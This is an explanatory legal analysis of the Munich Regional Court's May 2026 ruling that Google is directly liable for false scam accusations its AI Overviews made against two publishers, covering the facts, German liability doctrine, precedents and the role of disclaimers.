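# The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews and the effect of disclaimers

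## The false answer, the complaint and the ruling

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court Munich I ordered Google to stop spreading false statements about two Munich publishers. The statements came from an AI Overview, the summary that a generative AI model writes above Google's ordinary search results, shown to German users as "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI). According to the overview, the publishers ran scams, lured customers into subscription traps and kept changing their names to avoid detection. The court held that this text was Google's own statement, not a display of other people's web pages, and granted most of what the publishers had asked for.

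The judgment, cited as LG München I (2026), case number 26 O 869/26, omits many names, but the parties are still recognisable. Two publishers brought the case against the Google company that runs google.de. One is a publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells its books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes mostly on technology and history under the name GeraMond. An English translation of the certified copy, Munich Regional Court I (2026), lists three judges of the court's 26th Civil Chamber, which specialises in press and defamation law, according to the German news agency dpa's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026).

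The court found in paragraph 43 of the ruling that the overview contained no notice that its content might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide what effect a clear notice would have had. News reports in June often overstated the ruling as meaning that disclaimers do not protect the operator of an AI system.

Many of the same reports also have the date wrong. The judges heard the parties on 23 April and gave judgment on Thursday 28 May. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, an early report from a trade site for online advertising, gives the correct date. The case drew attention only twelve days after the judgment, on 9 June, when The Decoder published what seems to have been the first report, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A day later Belanger (2026), in *Nobody needs AI to search the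 Internet, court says*, covered the case for the American technology site Ars Technica and credited The Decoder with spotting it, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, covered it for The Next Web. Wide coverage came on Friday 12 June, when the news agencies took up the story. Both dpa and Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, wrote that the court had ruled that day, which is fifteen days too late. The agencies probably mistook the day the news reached them for the day of the decision.

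### How an AI Overview works

Google's ordinary search matches the user's words against web pages, sorts the matches by likely relevance and shows each one as a link, usually with a snippet (a few lines of preview text from the page). For an AI Overview, a generative model condenses representative results into a text of its own, which appears with links to third-party pages. Paragraph 3 of the judgment also describes two clickable elements. Individual passages of the overview carry a small link symbol that opens a box with search results for that passage. Three stacked dots beside the overview open another box, "Informationen zur Quelle" (source information), with further explanations.

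A Berlin regional court described AI Overviews in much the same way in a trademark dispute about perfumes, calling them automatically generated summaries of the search results (LG Berlin II, 2026). It distinguished them from AI Mode ("KI Modus"), a separate part of Google Search in which a model answers in full text. Google had recently added both. The Munich case concerns only the AI Overview.

The link symbols look like footnotes, but the linked page does not necessarily support the sentence next to the symbol. The Munich court described the links as leading to results that may be relevant as a reference or for a deeper search. The Decoder reports on one test of AI Overviews, which the AI start-up Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. With the Gemini 3 model, AI Overviews answered correctly 91 percent of the time, but for 56 percent of those correct answers, the sources that Google linked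 did not back up the answer. In the Munich case, the answer was false, yet it came with a link that seemed to support it.

A Google spokesperson told The Decoder, in a statement the site added to its report on 11 June, that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". The company conceded that they can occasionally miss context or misread a page, but said that traditional search results can too.

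### The two overviews

The search that led to the case combined the name of the shop, Verlagshaus24, with "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam or fraudulent scheme. Google's autocomplete function, which suggests ways to finish a query, offered the second word when a user typed the shop's name. Google did not dispute this, as the court noted in paragraph 22. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, also starts its account of the case with this suggestion. The suggestion made it easier for the false answer to reach people, since a customer who only wanted to buy a magazine and suspected nothing was one click away from asking Google about a scam.

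On 20 January 2026 that search produced the first of the two overviews in the case. The copy of the judgment in the Bavarian state's legal database, LG München I (2026), reproduces it in full. The text began with "Yes", although the user had typed only two nouns and had not asked a question. According to the overview, Verlagshaus24 "is known for dubious business practices" and people often perceived it as a scam, especially in connection with subscription traps. The names of two other companies followed in brackets. The overview went on to describe problems with cancelling digital subscriptions, customers who had paid and still received demands, and a firm that often changed its names and web addresses.

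Under the heading "Features of the alleged scam" came five points:

- Customers ended up in paid subscriptions without knowing it, often after an enquiry about a special topic.
- Those who did not pay heard from debt collectors, one of which the overview named.
- Digital content that customers had paid for stayed locked, and support did not react.
- The firm was hard to reach by telephone and ignored letters.
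- It traded under various names so that people would find it harder to identify.

Then followed advice, under "What you can do". Readers should refuse unjustified demands, object by registered letter, cancel on time and keep records, look for a specialised lawyer, and check reviews and forums. The overview closed by urging "extreme" caution, because this was a known scheme that sold subscriptions in a dubious way and ran debt collection. (The court later refused to ban an accusation in almost those words, on the ground that neither overview contained it. That is hard to square with the closing sentence, unless one stresses that its grammatical subject is the "scheme" and not the publisher.)

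The false answer reads like a warning from a consumer advice centre. It contains a finding, a list of warning signs, instructions for victims, and advice that customers withhold money from a company that, as far as the evidence showed, had no connection with the traders named beside it.

Six days later, on 26 January, a repeat search produced a different but similar text. It also began with "Yes", but was slightly softer, citing "indications" of scams and dubious practices in connection with Verlagshaus24. The overview now gave the shop an alias, which was the name of another company. It also added accusations that people received unexpected bills for entries in business directories or for "Premium Gold Packages" after telephone calls that many of them could not remember. It repeated the accusations about trouble cancelling subscriptions and unreachable service numbers. The first text had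 mentioned the subsidiary GeraMond, misspelled and in brackets, but the second did not, so the court held that both overviews affected the publishing house and only the first affected GeraMond.

The two texts differ because the model can write its summary anew, whereas a newspaper article stays the same until an editor changes it. Two people who enter the same words a week apart may therefore read different accusations against the same company. By the time someone complains about an AI Overview, the text may already have changed, though not necessarily for the better.

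### How one accusation changed its target

The accusation about telephone calls can be traced to an article on a law firm's website. Its title begins "Vorsicht vor" ("Beware of"), followed by a name that the published judgment leaves blank. The overviews cited the article as their first source, although it does not refer to either publisher. The court nevertheless had little doubt that the accusation was based on the article. It said in paragraph 76 that the connection was recognisable because the overview linked to the article for exactly this point.

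The lawyers' article warned about someone else. The search for Verlagshaus24 and "Betrugsmasche" brought that article into the material for the summary. The model then directed the accusation at Verlagshaus24 and cited the article as the source. It described the practice more or less accurately and changed only the name of the accused. The accusation was odd, because firms buy business directory entries from directory companies, and Verlagshaus24 sells books and magazines. But a reader would have needed to know the shop to notice. Anyone who clicked on the link would have found a real warning from real lawyers, and could have discovered the error only by noticing that the article didn't name Verlagshaus24.

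The publishers said that information about other companies had got into the text. The most likely cause is that one of those companies has a name similar to the shop's, although the court did not examine how the model merged them. The court accepted for the purposes of the injunction that no connection existed, because the publishers had submitted a sworn statement saying so, Google had not substantively rebutted it, and none of the linked pages suggested a connection.

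Treating several unrelated companies as one also seems to have made the publisher look suspicious, because it then appeared to operate under several names. The first overview presented this as a sign that the publisher had something to hide, and the names it listed as evidence included those of the unrelated companies. Google did point the court to forum posts in which customers complained about changes to the publisher's name and web addresses. But the court found in paragraph 35 that no linked page contained the claim that the publisher switched between its own name and those of the other companies.

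Press accounts went beyond the evidence in describing the other companies. The Decoder wrote that the AI had mixed up the publishers with "genuinely sketchy companies", and Connor called those companies "genuinely shady". The court had to decide whether the publishers had anything to do with the other companies, and it made no finding on whether those companies deserved their reputation.

### From the complaint to the judgment

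On 2 February 2026, one week after the second overview, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google. They demanded that it stop showing the text and sign a declaration promising to pay a penalty if it showed it again. This is the usual first step in such disputes in Germany, because a signed declaration normally makes a lawsuit unnecessary. The lawyers also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. The publishers then resubmitted the complaint through the form.

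On 10 February, another search still produced an overview that was similar in its main points. Google's next recorded response was on 24 February, twenty-two days after the letter, when it asked for more information about the complaint.

The accusations later disappeared, and the new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher's business with the "dubious" company that came up in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. The new text showed that the feature could produce a correct summary even though it had earlier merged the companies, but it gave the publishers no assurance that the next summary would be correct. Google had still not signed the declaration.

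The publishers applied for a court order, and at the hearing on 23 April Google contested almost everything, including whether the overviews had ever appeared as the publishers described them. The texts were no longer online, so the publishers might have had no proof if they had not saved copies at once. They had emails with both overviews attached and a printout of the entire first page of results from the February search, and the court found this sufficient (paragraph 32).

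Google mainly argued that it ran a search engine that automatically displayed third parties' information, and that it did not adopt this information as its own in the overview. It said it therefore had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation of the law, and that neither the letter nor the online form had done so. Google said it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and that the complaint had not explained why the remaining accusations were untrue. It also said it was unclear why these publishers were affected at all, because the text did not give the publishing house's company name and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. Google also produced critical customer reviews and forum posts to show that the overview had some basis on the web.

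This defence has some merit. Search engines receive complaints from companies that just want their bad reviews removed, and a web form does not show whether two firms are connected. But this reasoning holds only if the text was someone else's. If the accusation first appeared in Google's overview, only Google could have known what it was based on. Much of the judgment depends on this point.

### The legal terms

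German law calls a person who unlawfully interferes with somebody else's rights, or threatens to, a *Störer* ("interferer"). The injured party can demand that an interferer stop, and does not have to prove fault. A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false story about a company. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to somebody else's infringement, and is liable only if it breaches a duty to check.

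That duty is light for search engines. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2018 that a search engine operator need not inspect web pages before listing them. The operator has to act once a specific complaint makes it aware of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The test of "making content one's own" (*Zu-eigen-Machen*) lies between these two positions. Under this test, content counts as the operator's own if a reasonable average user, looking at all the circumstances, would think the operator has taken responsibility for it. The court advises restraint in reaching that conclusion.

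The importance of the complaint history depends on whether Google was an indirect or a direct interferer. If it was an indirect interferer, it had no duty to act before 2 February, and afterwards only if the letter revealed an obvious violation. If it was a direct interferer, it was liable for the overview as a speaker is liable for a statement. The Munich court chose direct liability because the overview contained statements that did not appear on the linked pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and sees the novelty in this theory of liability. That seems right, since companies have long sued over false accusations and the facts would have made an easy case against a newspaper.

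The publishers relied on the company personality right. The German constitution protects the personality of individuals, including their reputation, and the courts have extended part of this protection to companies, covering their standing as businesses and employers. A court has to weigh this right against the freedom of expression of whoever made the statement. As a rule, a company must put up with true statements of fact that damage it, but not with false ones. The publishers had to take this route because the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have false data about them erased, protects only individuals. The EU's AI Act did not help them either, because the court read it as offering a complaint to a supervisory authority and leaving remedies under national law unchanged.

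Google relied on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A company that stores content for others is not liable for it as long as the company does not know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. The exemption exists for services such as forums and video platforms, whose operators cannot review everything users upload. The Munich judges pointed out in paragraph 28 that a court may order a host to end an infringement even where the exemption applies. They held that Google could not claim the exemption anyway, because the overview went beyond hosting.

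The publishers obtained a preliminary injunction, a fast court order to stop doing something. The applicant does not need full proof, only a credible claim, and a sworn statement can be enough. This is how the publishers could show within a few months that they had no connection with the other companies. The matter must also be urgent. Google argued unsuccessfully that it no longer was, because the text was gone. Because the procedure is quick, its result is provisional, and the parties can still contest the dispute in a full lawsuit with witnesses and experts.

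Headlines called Google "liable", which will suggest damages to many readers. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings, and the court awarded none; it ordered Google to stop, under threat of fines. The English translation is titled "Final Judgment", for the German *Endurteil*, which means that the judgment concludes the case before this particular court. Such a judgment can still be appealed, and Google announced an appeal.

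The case came to Munich because of where the publishers are. Under EU rules on jurisdiction, a company can sue over an alleged online attack on its reputation in the country where its interests are centred, even if the defendant is based abroad. German civil cases begin in a local court (*Amtsgericht*) or, if more is at stake, in a regional court (*Landgericht*) such as Munich I. The losing party in a regional court can appeal to a higher regional court (*Oberlandesgericht*). An ordinary lawsuit may then go on to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, on points of law, but preliminary injunction cases end at the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice could therefore rule on AI Overviews only if somebody brought a full lawsuit and appealed it that far. Until that happens, a regional court in Berlin or Frankfurt can answer the same questions differently from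 Munich's.

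## Why the court treated the answer as Google's own statement

The Munich court regarded the overview as Google's own content and therefore regarded Google as a direct interferer. It explained why in paragraphs 30 to 47 of the judgment.

### The test for own content

Content counts as a search engine operator's own if the operator produced it or adopted it from a third party, which German lawyers call making content one's own. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) set out both possibilities in its decision on Google's search results, BGH (2018). It had already ruled in a review portal case, *Störerhaftung des Betreibers eines Bewertungsportals* (BGH, 2017), that a portal operator is directly liable for users' posts it has adopted.

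Adoption depends on whether a reasonable average user would think the operator has taken responsibility for the content. The BGH's call for restraint here is sensible, since adoption makes a company liable for someone else's words.

In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators, law professors Oster and Busch (2026) collected the case law on when an operator adopts someone else's statements as its own. An operator adopts users' posts, for example, if it checks what they say, or if it works someone else's statement into its own train of thought so that the whole appears to be its own. A clause in the terms of use saying that the operator does not wish to adopt anything does not protect the operator if its conduct suggests otherwise.

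The Munich judges quoted the test and the call for restraint in paragraph 31, and concluded two paragraphs later that the overviews were Google's own statement, made by its own AI. They did not say clearly which of the two routes they had taken. Most of their reasons concern how the text came about, which suggests the first route, that Google produced it. The call for restraint would then matter little, because it applies to other people's content. But in paragraph 81, on accusations that may have come from customer reviews, the court said that Google had made the claims its own, which is the second route.

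Commentators describe the result in different ways too. Vetrugno speaks of both authorship and adoption in the same paragraph. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in its *KI Flash* (2026), interprets the judgment as setting a relatively low threshold for adoption. Oster and Busch treat AI answers as the operator's own content from the start and use adoption only as a fallback. The difference could matter on appeal, because if the higher court sees the overview as third-party content, it will have to take the call for restraint seriously and ask how an average user would have understood the text. The Munich court addressed that question only briefly, mostly in paragraph 43, where it rejected the argument that users can check the links.

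### The grounds for attributing the text to Google

The court's first ground was the overview's wording and structure (paragraph 34). A results page shows links and snippets, whereas the overview summarised and evaluated the results in its own words. It opened with "Yes", confirming the suspicion in the query, and the court held that this already went beyond presenting links. It then gave a summary, the features of the alleged scam and advice, an arrangement that none of the linked pages had. The advice to withhold payment is probably the clearest sign that the overview was Google's own statement, since a list of links contains no such advice.

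In the same paragraph, the court reasoned that Google has to accept the AI's results as its own because Google introduced the AI and offers it to users, and nobody else can influence its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to a third ground, introduced with "above all", that the overview contained claims no linked page made (paragraph 35). The judges added that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's warning would hardly have appeared, and certainly not as the first source for these claims. The point about whether the warning would have appeared is speculative, because an ordinary search for "Betrugsmasche" might well turn up a lawyer's warning about another company. The point about its use as a source is stronger, because in a list of results the article would have been a warning about the company in its title, and only the overview presented it as evidence against Verlagshaus24.

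Because all three grounds applied, the court did not have to decide whether the first two would have been enough. The judgment therefore does not settle what happens when an overview accurately restates a source that is wrong. The headnotes to LG München I in the Bavarian database, which were written by editors rather than the judges, are broader. They describe AI overviews in a search engine as the operator's own content, without limiting this to overviews that contain invented claims.

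Oster and Busch defend the broad version. They consider invented content clearly the operator's own, because it can't be attributed to a third party, but they also count a faithful summary as the operator's content. If a model turns an academic article into bullet points, the bullet points are no longer the author's text, and the author may well disagree with them. They make an exception where users can clearly see that the answer only reproduces someone else's words, as in a marked quotation. They cite the legal writers Kastl-Riemann and Hotz, who also regard AI answers as the operator's own content.

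The control argument needs more care than the court gave it. Google can control an algorithm without knowing each text it produces, and the people who write web pages also influence the summaries. Control is a good reason to attribute the false connection to Google alone, but it does less to settle how strict the liability should be. In 2013 the BGH was lenient towards a function that Google controlled just as fully.

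#### The reference to the AI Act

In paragraph 36 the court said that Google had to answer for the statement as a provider, "also" within the meaning of Article 3(3) of the AI Act. Google and its overviews fit that article's definition of a provider, which is roughly anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark.

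The court cited Article 3(3) of the AI Act in brackets, although it had held ten paragraphs earlier that the Act did not apply. It had held this only because the Act gave the publishers no claim they could use. The Act can still contain a fitting description of a company's role. PPC Land calls the reference a "quiet but notable move" that anchors responsibility for an AI system's output in national civil law. That probably overstates its importance, since Article 3(3) does not say who is liable to a defamed company and the court's reasoning would stand without it. The reference serves mainly as rhetorical support, by showing that EU law also assigns duties to the company that offers the system.

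### The 2018 decision on search results

Both sides cited two earlier BGH decisions about Google. In the 2018 case, the claimants wanted Google to stop listing pages on which other people had insulted them over their alleged role in an internet forum. They also asked for a search filter, the authors' names and money, but lost on every point. The linked pages were not Google's content, because other people had put them online and Google had not adopted them merely by including them in an automatically compiled index. Google could still have been indirectly liable, but the BGH did not regard the insults as obviously unlawful, so Google had no duty to act.

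The BGH had several reasons for this leniency, and the Munich court dealt with most of them.

People need search engines to find their way through the data on the internet, so courts must not impose duties that endanger search engines or make them disproportionately hard to run. The Munich judges accepted this for links but not for the AI Overview (paragraph 40), because the links already make the data usable. The overview adds an evaluation by a system that users cannot easily see into, and steers them towards a particular answer. Many people may find that convenient, but they could search the web without it. Vetrugno considers this the sharpest part of the reasoning, because a feature loses this protection once it is no longer indispensable.

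A search engine usually has no legal relationship with the people whose pages it lists. It cannot ask them whether a customer really was cheated, so it is badly placed to investigate a complaint. According to paragraphs 39 and 45 of the Munich judgment, this difficulty does not arise with an overview, because Google can compare the text with its source pages without anyone's help. In this case, searching the cited article for the name "Verlagshaus24" would have found nothing.

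The BGH thought an operator could not practically inspect everything it indexes, and feared that a duty to do so would call the whole business model into question. The Munich court answered that the overview is a new, limited text that Google itself generates and could check, if necessary with automated controls.

This last answer is only partly convincing, because comparing a claim with its sources can show that it lacks support but not that it is true. Some of the accusations in the first overview may have had a basis in customer reviews. The court banned those as well, because reviews by unknown users did not establish that the accusations were true (paragraphs 80 and 81). Google can therefore be liable for claims that pass the check the court described as feasible. To verify such claims, Google would need to know what happened between a shop and its customers, which is the same problem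 an ordinary search engine has.

The Munich judges did not discuss another reason from 2018, the risk of what lawyers call overblocking. An operator that is liable for links may remove them whenever somebody complains, even if the page is lawful, and the whole page then becomes practically impossible to find. The risk is smaller with an overview, since Google can delete a sentence from its summary and leave the underlying pages in the list. But Google might still make its summaries too cautious.

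It is also not certain that Google would have won under the 2018 rule. The BGH's examples of violations that can be obvious at first glance included child pornography, calls for violence and obvious cases of mistaken identity, and the publishers complained about mistaken identity. Google's reply that it could not know of any connection would have been fair if the overview had cited a page asserting one. But the cited article did not mention the publishers, which made the mistake much easier to see. The Munich court did not need to decide this because it did not apply the 2018 rule.

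### The 2013 decision on autocomplete

The second precedent is closer to the Munich case and harder to reconcile with the court's reasoning. In May 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics found that Google's autocomplete suggested "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) after his name. He and the company said that he had no connection to either and that no search result indicated one.

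The courts in Cologne dismissed their claim. In the appeal court's view, a suggestion meant only that other people had typed these words together, or that the words occurred on linked pages, and that was true. The legal writers Härting, Heckmann and Brosch had taken a similar view, while Weltig and Seitz disagreed. The appeal court's reasoning is an early form of Google's argument in Munich that the machine merely reflects existing content.

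The BGH rejected this argument in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). People who search expect a suggestion to have something to do with the name they typed, so the words implied a real connection between the man and fraud. Google's program, not a third party, had evaluated users' behaviour and combined the terms. The suggestions were therefore Google's "own" content, directly attributable to it, and the hosting exemption of the time did not cover them.

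The rest of the decision helps the publishers less, because the BGH declined to hold Google liable for every harmful suggestion. Developing the software was a legitimate business activity, it did not aim at defaming anybody, and a defamatory combination arose only when users behaved in a certain way. Google could be blamed only for an omission, namely not taking enough precautions. The BGH limits liability for omissions to what is possible and reasonable, and it found a general advance check of all suggestions unreasonable. Google had to act once it knew of a violation, and from then on had to prevent further violations of the same kind. The BGH sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne to examine whether Google had breached this duty.

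The Munich court distinguished the autocomplete case in paragraph 42. The publishers were not attacking the suggested word "Betrugsmasche" or the individual search results. They were attacking a text that weighed the results, evaluated their content and formulated an answer, where autocomplete had only offered a question. (The law firm comment TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* thinks that the suggested word probably contributed to the finding of direct liability. The judges mentioned it only when they dealt with the wording of the application and the evidence, and in paragraph 42 they expressly set it aside.)

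The overview went further than a suggested word, giving several paragraphs of accusations with advice for victims. A user who sees "fraud" suggested after a name may wonder whether it is true, but the overview presented the accusation as true from its first word. Google also contributed more to the result. The autocomplete program largely counted what users had typed, whereas the model made a connection that nobody had typed or published.

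The court's argument about indispensability is weaker. In paragraph 44 it said that both precedents rested on keeping the search engine functional, and that search works without overviews. But search also works without autocomplete. In 2013 the BGH protected a search engine with a suggestion function, which is a convenience that helps people search quickly. Google can argue on appeal that an overview is the same sort of convenience. The publishers will then have to rely on the difference between a suggestion and an answer.

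### The gap in protection and the hosting exemption

The court also declined to transfer the two precedents because of what doing so would mean for the victim (paragraph 46). When a search engine links to a defamatory page, the victim can sue whoever wrote the page, so limited duties for the search engine are tolerable. When the false claim first appears in the overview, the victim has no other author to sue. The law firm that published the warning had said nothing about Verlagshaus24, so it could not be ordered to stop making the claim. If Google then had to act only on obvious violations, a company could do nothing about a falsehood that takes some investigation to uncover.

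This argument is strong but narrower than it may seem. It shows that limiting liability to *obvious* violations would leave victims without protection, but not that Google must be liable before anybody has complained. A victim who can get any false statement removed after notice has a remedy, though a late one. The argument also doesn't apply to an overview that accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, because the victim can still sue the page's author. The judges therefore limited it to independent statements like those in this case.

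The court dealt with the hosting exemption in a single sentence (paragraph 47), and Oster and Busch explain more fully why it does not apply. The exemption covers only information that a user has provided, and nobody had provided Google with a statement that Verlagshaus24 billed people for directory entries. They add that the exemption would not protect Google even if the overview were regarded as third-party content. Under the case law of the EU Court of Justice, a host loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the content, and an AI search engine rewrites and mixes what it finds.

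Automating the process does not make Google a neutral host either. The 2013 judgment had already found that autocomplete was more than a technical, automatic and passive service, and a model that writes paragraphs is less neutral than a program that completes search terms.

If AI answers fall outside the Digital Services Act, the Act's duties may cease to apply along with its exemptions. One of those duties is to run a system through which people can report illegal content. Oster and Busch see a considerable gap here and want the EU legislature to close it. They say it arose because the EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its drafters did not have AI search engines in mind.

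### Does liability begin only with a complaint?

Paragraph 45 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reasoning. A direct interferer is normally liable even if nobody has complained yet, but the court remarked that a duty to check the content might arise only once somebody has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It left the question open because nobody disputed that the publishers had complained. It did reject limiting the duty to obvious violations. Two paragraphs later, it concluded that Google was a direct interferer and could not rely on a notice-and-takedown procedure.

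TCI Law writes that the court rejected notice and takedown, while PPC Land reports that it left open whether a duty triggered by notice might suffice. The ruling contains a passage that supports each account. Most plausibly, the judges believed that Google was liable from the start and added in paragraph 45 that it would have lost even under a milder rule, because it had not compared the overview with its sources after the complaint.

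The milder rule closely resembles the one from 2013. The Munich court wrote in paragraph 44 that both precedents required notice of an obvious violation, but only the 2018 decision says "obvious". The 2013 autocomplete judgment refers only to knowledge of a violation. Under that judgment, a statement can be directly attributable to an operator and still lead to liability only after notice, if the operator's fault is seen as a failure to take precautions. An appeal court could therefore agree that the overview was Google's own content, apply the autocomplete rule, and uphold the injunction on the ground that Google had notice and did too little.

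Oster and Busch see room for that, even though they classify AI answers as own content. In their view, the BGH in effect applied the hosting exemption to autocomplete by analogy, and the same considerations could apply to AI search with some modifications. The analogy would have to overcome the fact that no user supplied the information and that a search engine is not really a host. They also point out that only the EU Court of Justice could give a binding answer on the exemption.

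The question makes little difference to the two publishers, but it matters a great deal to a company that discovers a false overview about itself today. If liability begins with publication, the company can demand a binding promise in its first letter. Under the milder rule, that letter would only start Google's duty to check, and Google would not yet have done anything wrong.

### Two objections

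The objection that the model only condenses other people's pages fails on the facts of this case, but it is stronger when a summary stays close to its sources. LG Berlin II declined to treat AI texts about perfumes as Google's own commercial communication, and SKW Schwarz attribute the difference partly to those texts largely matching the linked results. They do not think the two rulings necessarily contradict each other. In each case, they would look at how far the text goes beyond its sources and how much it reads like an independent judgment.

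Still, anyone who shortens ten reviews to one sentence decides which complaints are typical and drops the phrases that show one angry customer was speaking. Google's overview presented the complaints it drew on, whatever they were, as "features" of a scam. The court relied on this kind of change in paragraph 81, when it held that Google had adopted the claims at least to the extent that it had reformulated them. On that reasoning, very few AI summaries would count as mere reproduction. Oster and Busch favour this result, which is the one operators have most reason to fear.

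The other objection is that strict liability might make AI search unworkable, because no operator can guarantee that a generative model makes no mistakes. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), thinks Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if a higher court upholds the judgment, though doing so would be messy. Chatbot companies could not do the same, because the generated answer is their whole product, and some might leave countries that follow the Munich ruling. Moody also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

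TCI Law describes a less drastic outcome that may be more likely, in which Google stops its AI from saying anything negative about companies or people because that is the safest course legally. A user who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt would then get no useful answer. TCI Law nevertheless agrees with the court that the AI's answers are Google's own statements, because an AI that Google deploys is not a third party. It adds that Google ran a very successful search engine for more than two decades without overviews.

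Google asserted at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court found that it had neither explained this nor offered evidence that made it credible (paragraph 44). That finding concerns what Google had shown in a fast procedure, so Google can still bring better evidence later. It may also not need to prove impossibility. In 2013 the BGH was satisfied that a general advance check would make the suggestion function unreasonably difficult to run, which is a lower standard.

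Oumi's test of AI Overviews shows that even outsiders can make the kind of comparison the court had in mind. But many of the correct answers in that test lacked support in the linked pages, so if Google suppressed every unsupported answer, it would lose many correct ones unless it also became much better at choosing its sources.

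## Why disclaimers did not protect Google

Google also argued that the overview should not be treated as its own statement because reasonable users do not take it for Google's position. It said these users see the links next to the text and realise that the summary draws on other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can compare the text with the linked pages and generally know that they have to, because nobody should blindly trust information from an AI.

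Google argued that, under the test for adopted content, it has not vouched for an overview if users regard it as an unchecked digest. This was the closest Google came to relying on a disclaimer. According to the judgment, it pointed to the links and to what people supposedly already know about AI, not to a warning on the page.

### The court's answer in paragraph 43

The judges first repeated that the AI Overview contained statements that were not on the linked pages. Readers who took those pages as the source of the whole text would therefore have been wrong.

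LG München I conceded that it "may be true" that users can compare the overview with the links and generally know that they need to. But it held that, as a rule, people remain liable for a statement even if others could disprove it through further research. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know 'information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted'* points out that a journalist who printed something false about Google could not escape liability by saying that readers can easily look it up. Without this rule, defamation law would cover very little, since a patient reader can disprove most false statements.

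The words "as a rule" allow for exceptions, but the judges did not name any. They supported the rule with case law about magazine covers.

### The front-page reader

German press law calls people who read only the cover of a magazine *Titelseitenleser*, or front-page readers. A publisher can be liable for a false statement on the cover, even if the article inside corrects it, if the statement is complete and makes sense without the article. The Munich court cited a 1998 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court and a 2014 decision of Munich's higher regional court for this rule. It also cited two decisions that apply the same idea to teasers, the short texts on a website or in an app that lead to a full article. One came from the higher regional court in Cologne in 2024, the other from the Munich court itself ten years earlier.

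The teasers are the better comparison because their readers, like those of an AI Overview, usually only have to click to learn more, whereas someone at a newsstand may have to buy the magazine. If the full article one click away does not excuse a teaser, the links in an overview can hardly excuse the overview. The publishers' case was even stronger than the usual teaser case in one respect. A teaser normally links to an article by the same publisher, which may correct a false impression, but Google's link led only to the law firm's warning about somebody else.

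The judges found that the overview met the condition because it was understandable by itself and made a complete statement. It also contained no hint that it could be read differently or that its content might be unreliable. Users therefore generally had no reason to check the answer.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the court's concession a few lines earlier that users know not to trust AI blindly. Such users would seem to have a reason to check every time. The two passages are consistent only if general knowledge about AI is not enough and something in the particular answer has to prompt the check. That view is defensible, since most people also know that newspapers get things wrong and newspapers are still liable, but the court did not state it explicitly. Its point was about what readers have reason to do, and it cited no evidence about how people read overviews.

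Google could also challenge the choice of reader. The test for adopted content refers to a reasonable user who considers all the circumstances, but in paragraph 43 the judges relied on someone who reads in a hurry. The best reply is probably that the court was deciding two separate issues, namely whose statement the overview was and whether the chance to check it excused a false statement. If Google produced the text, the court does not need the average user's view to attribute it to Google, and it can rely on the headline cases for the second issue. But this reply works only if the overview was Google's own product from the start, which the court never said quite clearly.

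Google had told the court that overviews help users. The judges observed that much of that benefit would disappear if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and opened every link. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* contains the same conflict. It says that overviews "can take the work out of searching" but further down advises users always to check important information in more than one place.

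The remark is effective against Google, which wanted credit for a convenience while expecting users to do the checking, but it is weaker as a legal reason. A product that needs checking and carries a warning may still be worth having, as a rough machine translation can be. The remark makes it hard for Google to argue that nobody relies on overviews, but it gives little indication of what would happen if Google accepted the loss of convenience and warned users properly.

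### Which notices the page contained

Paragraph 3 of the judgment mentions the label "Übersicht mit KI" ("overview with AI"), the link symbols and the three-dot menu. The judges call the label a *Hinweis* (notice), but in paragraph 43 they find no *Hinweis* of unreliability. So they evidently did not regard the label as a warning, although they never say so. This seems right, since the label describes how the text was produced, and readers have to work out what that means for its accuracy.

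It is less clear whether the menu's explanations included a caution about mistakes, because the judgment refers to an exhibit for their details. If they did, the court gave no weight to a caution that users had to open a menu to find, which would be consistent with how it treated the inside pages of a magazine.

The copy of the LG München I ruling in the Bavarian database reproduces the screenshots. They show the label and the text, but no warning about errors. The screenshots may be cropped, however, so a warning could have appeared further down the page.

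The overviews used some cautious wording, with "alleged" in a heading of the first and "indications" in the second. Neither word helped Google, and the order forbids it to claim even that there are indications of scams at the publishing house. The advice to look at reviews and forums, which the court did not discuss, came closest to suggesting that readers check, but it was about checking the shop, not Google's answer.

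Google does publish warnings elsewhere. The help page says AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". The judgment doesn't mention this page, and a customer who wanted to buy a railway magazine is unlikely to have read it first.

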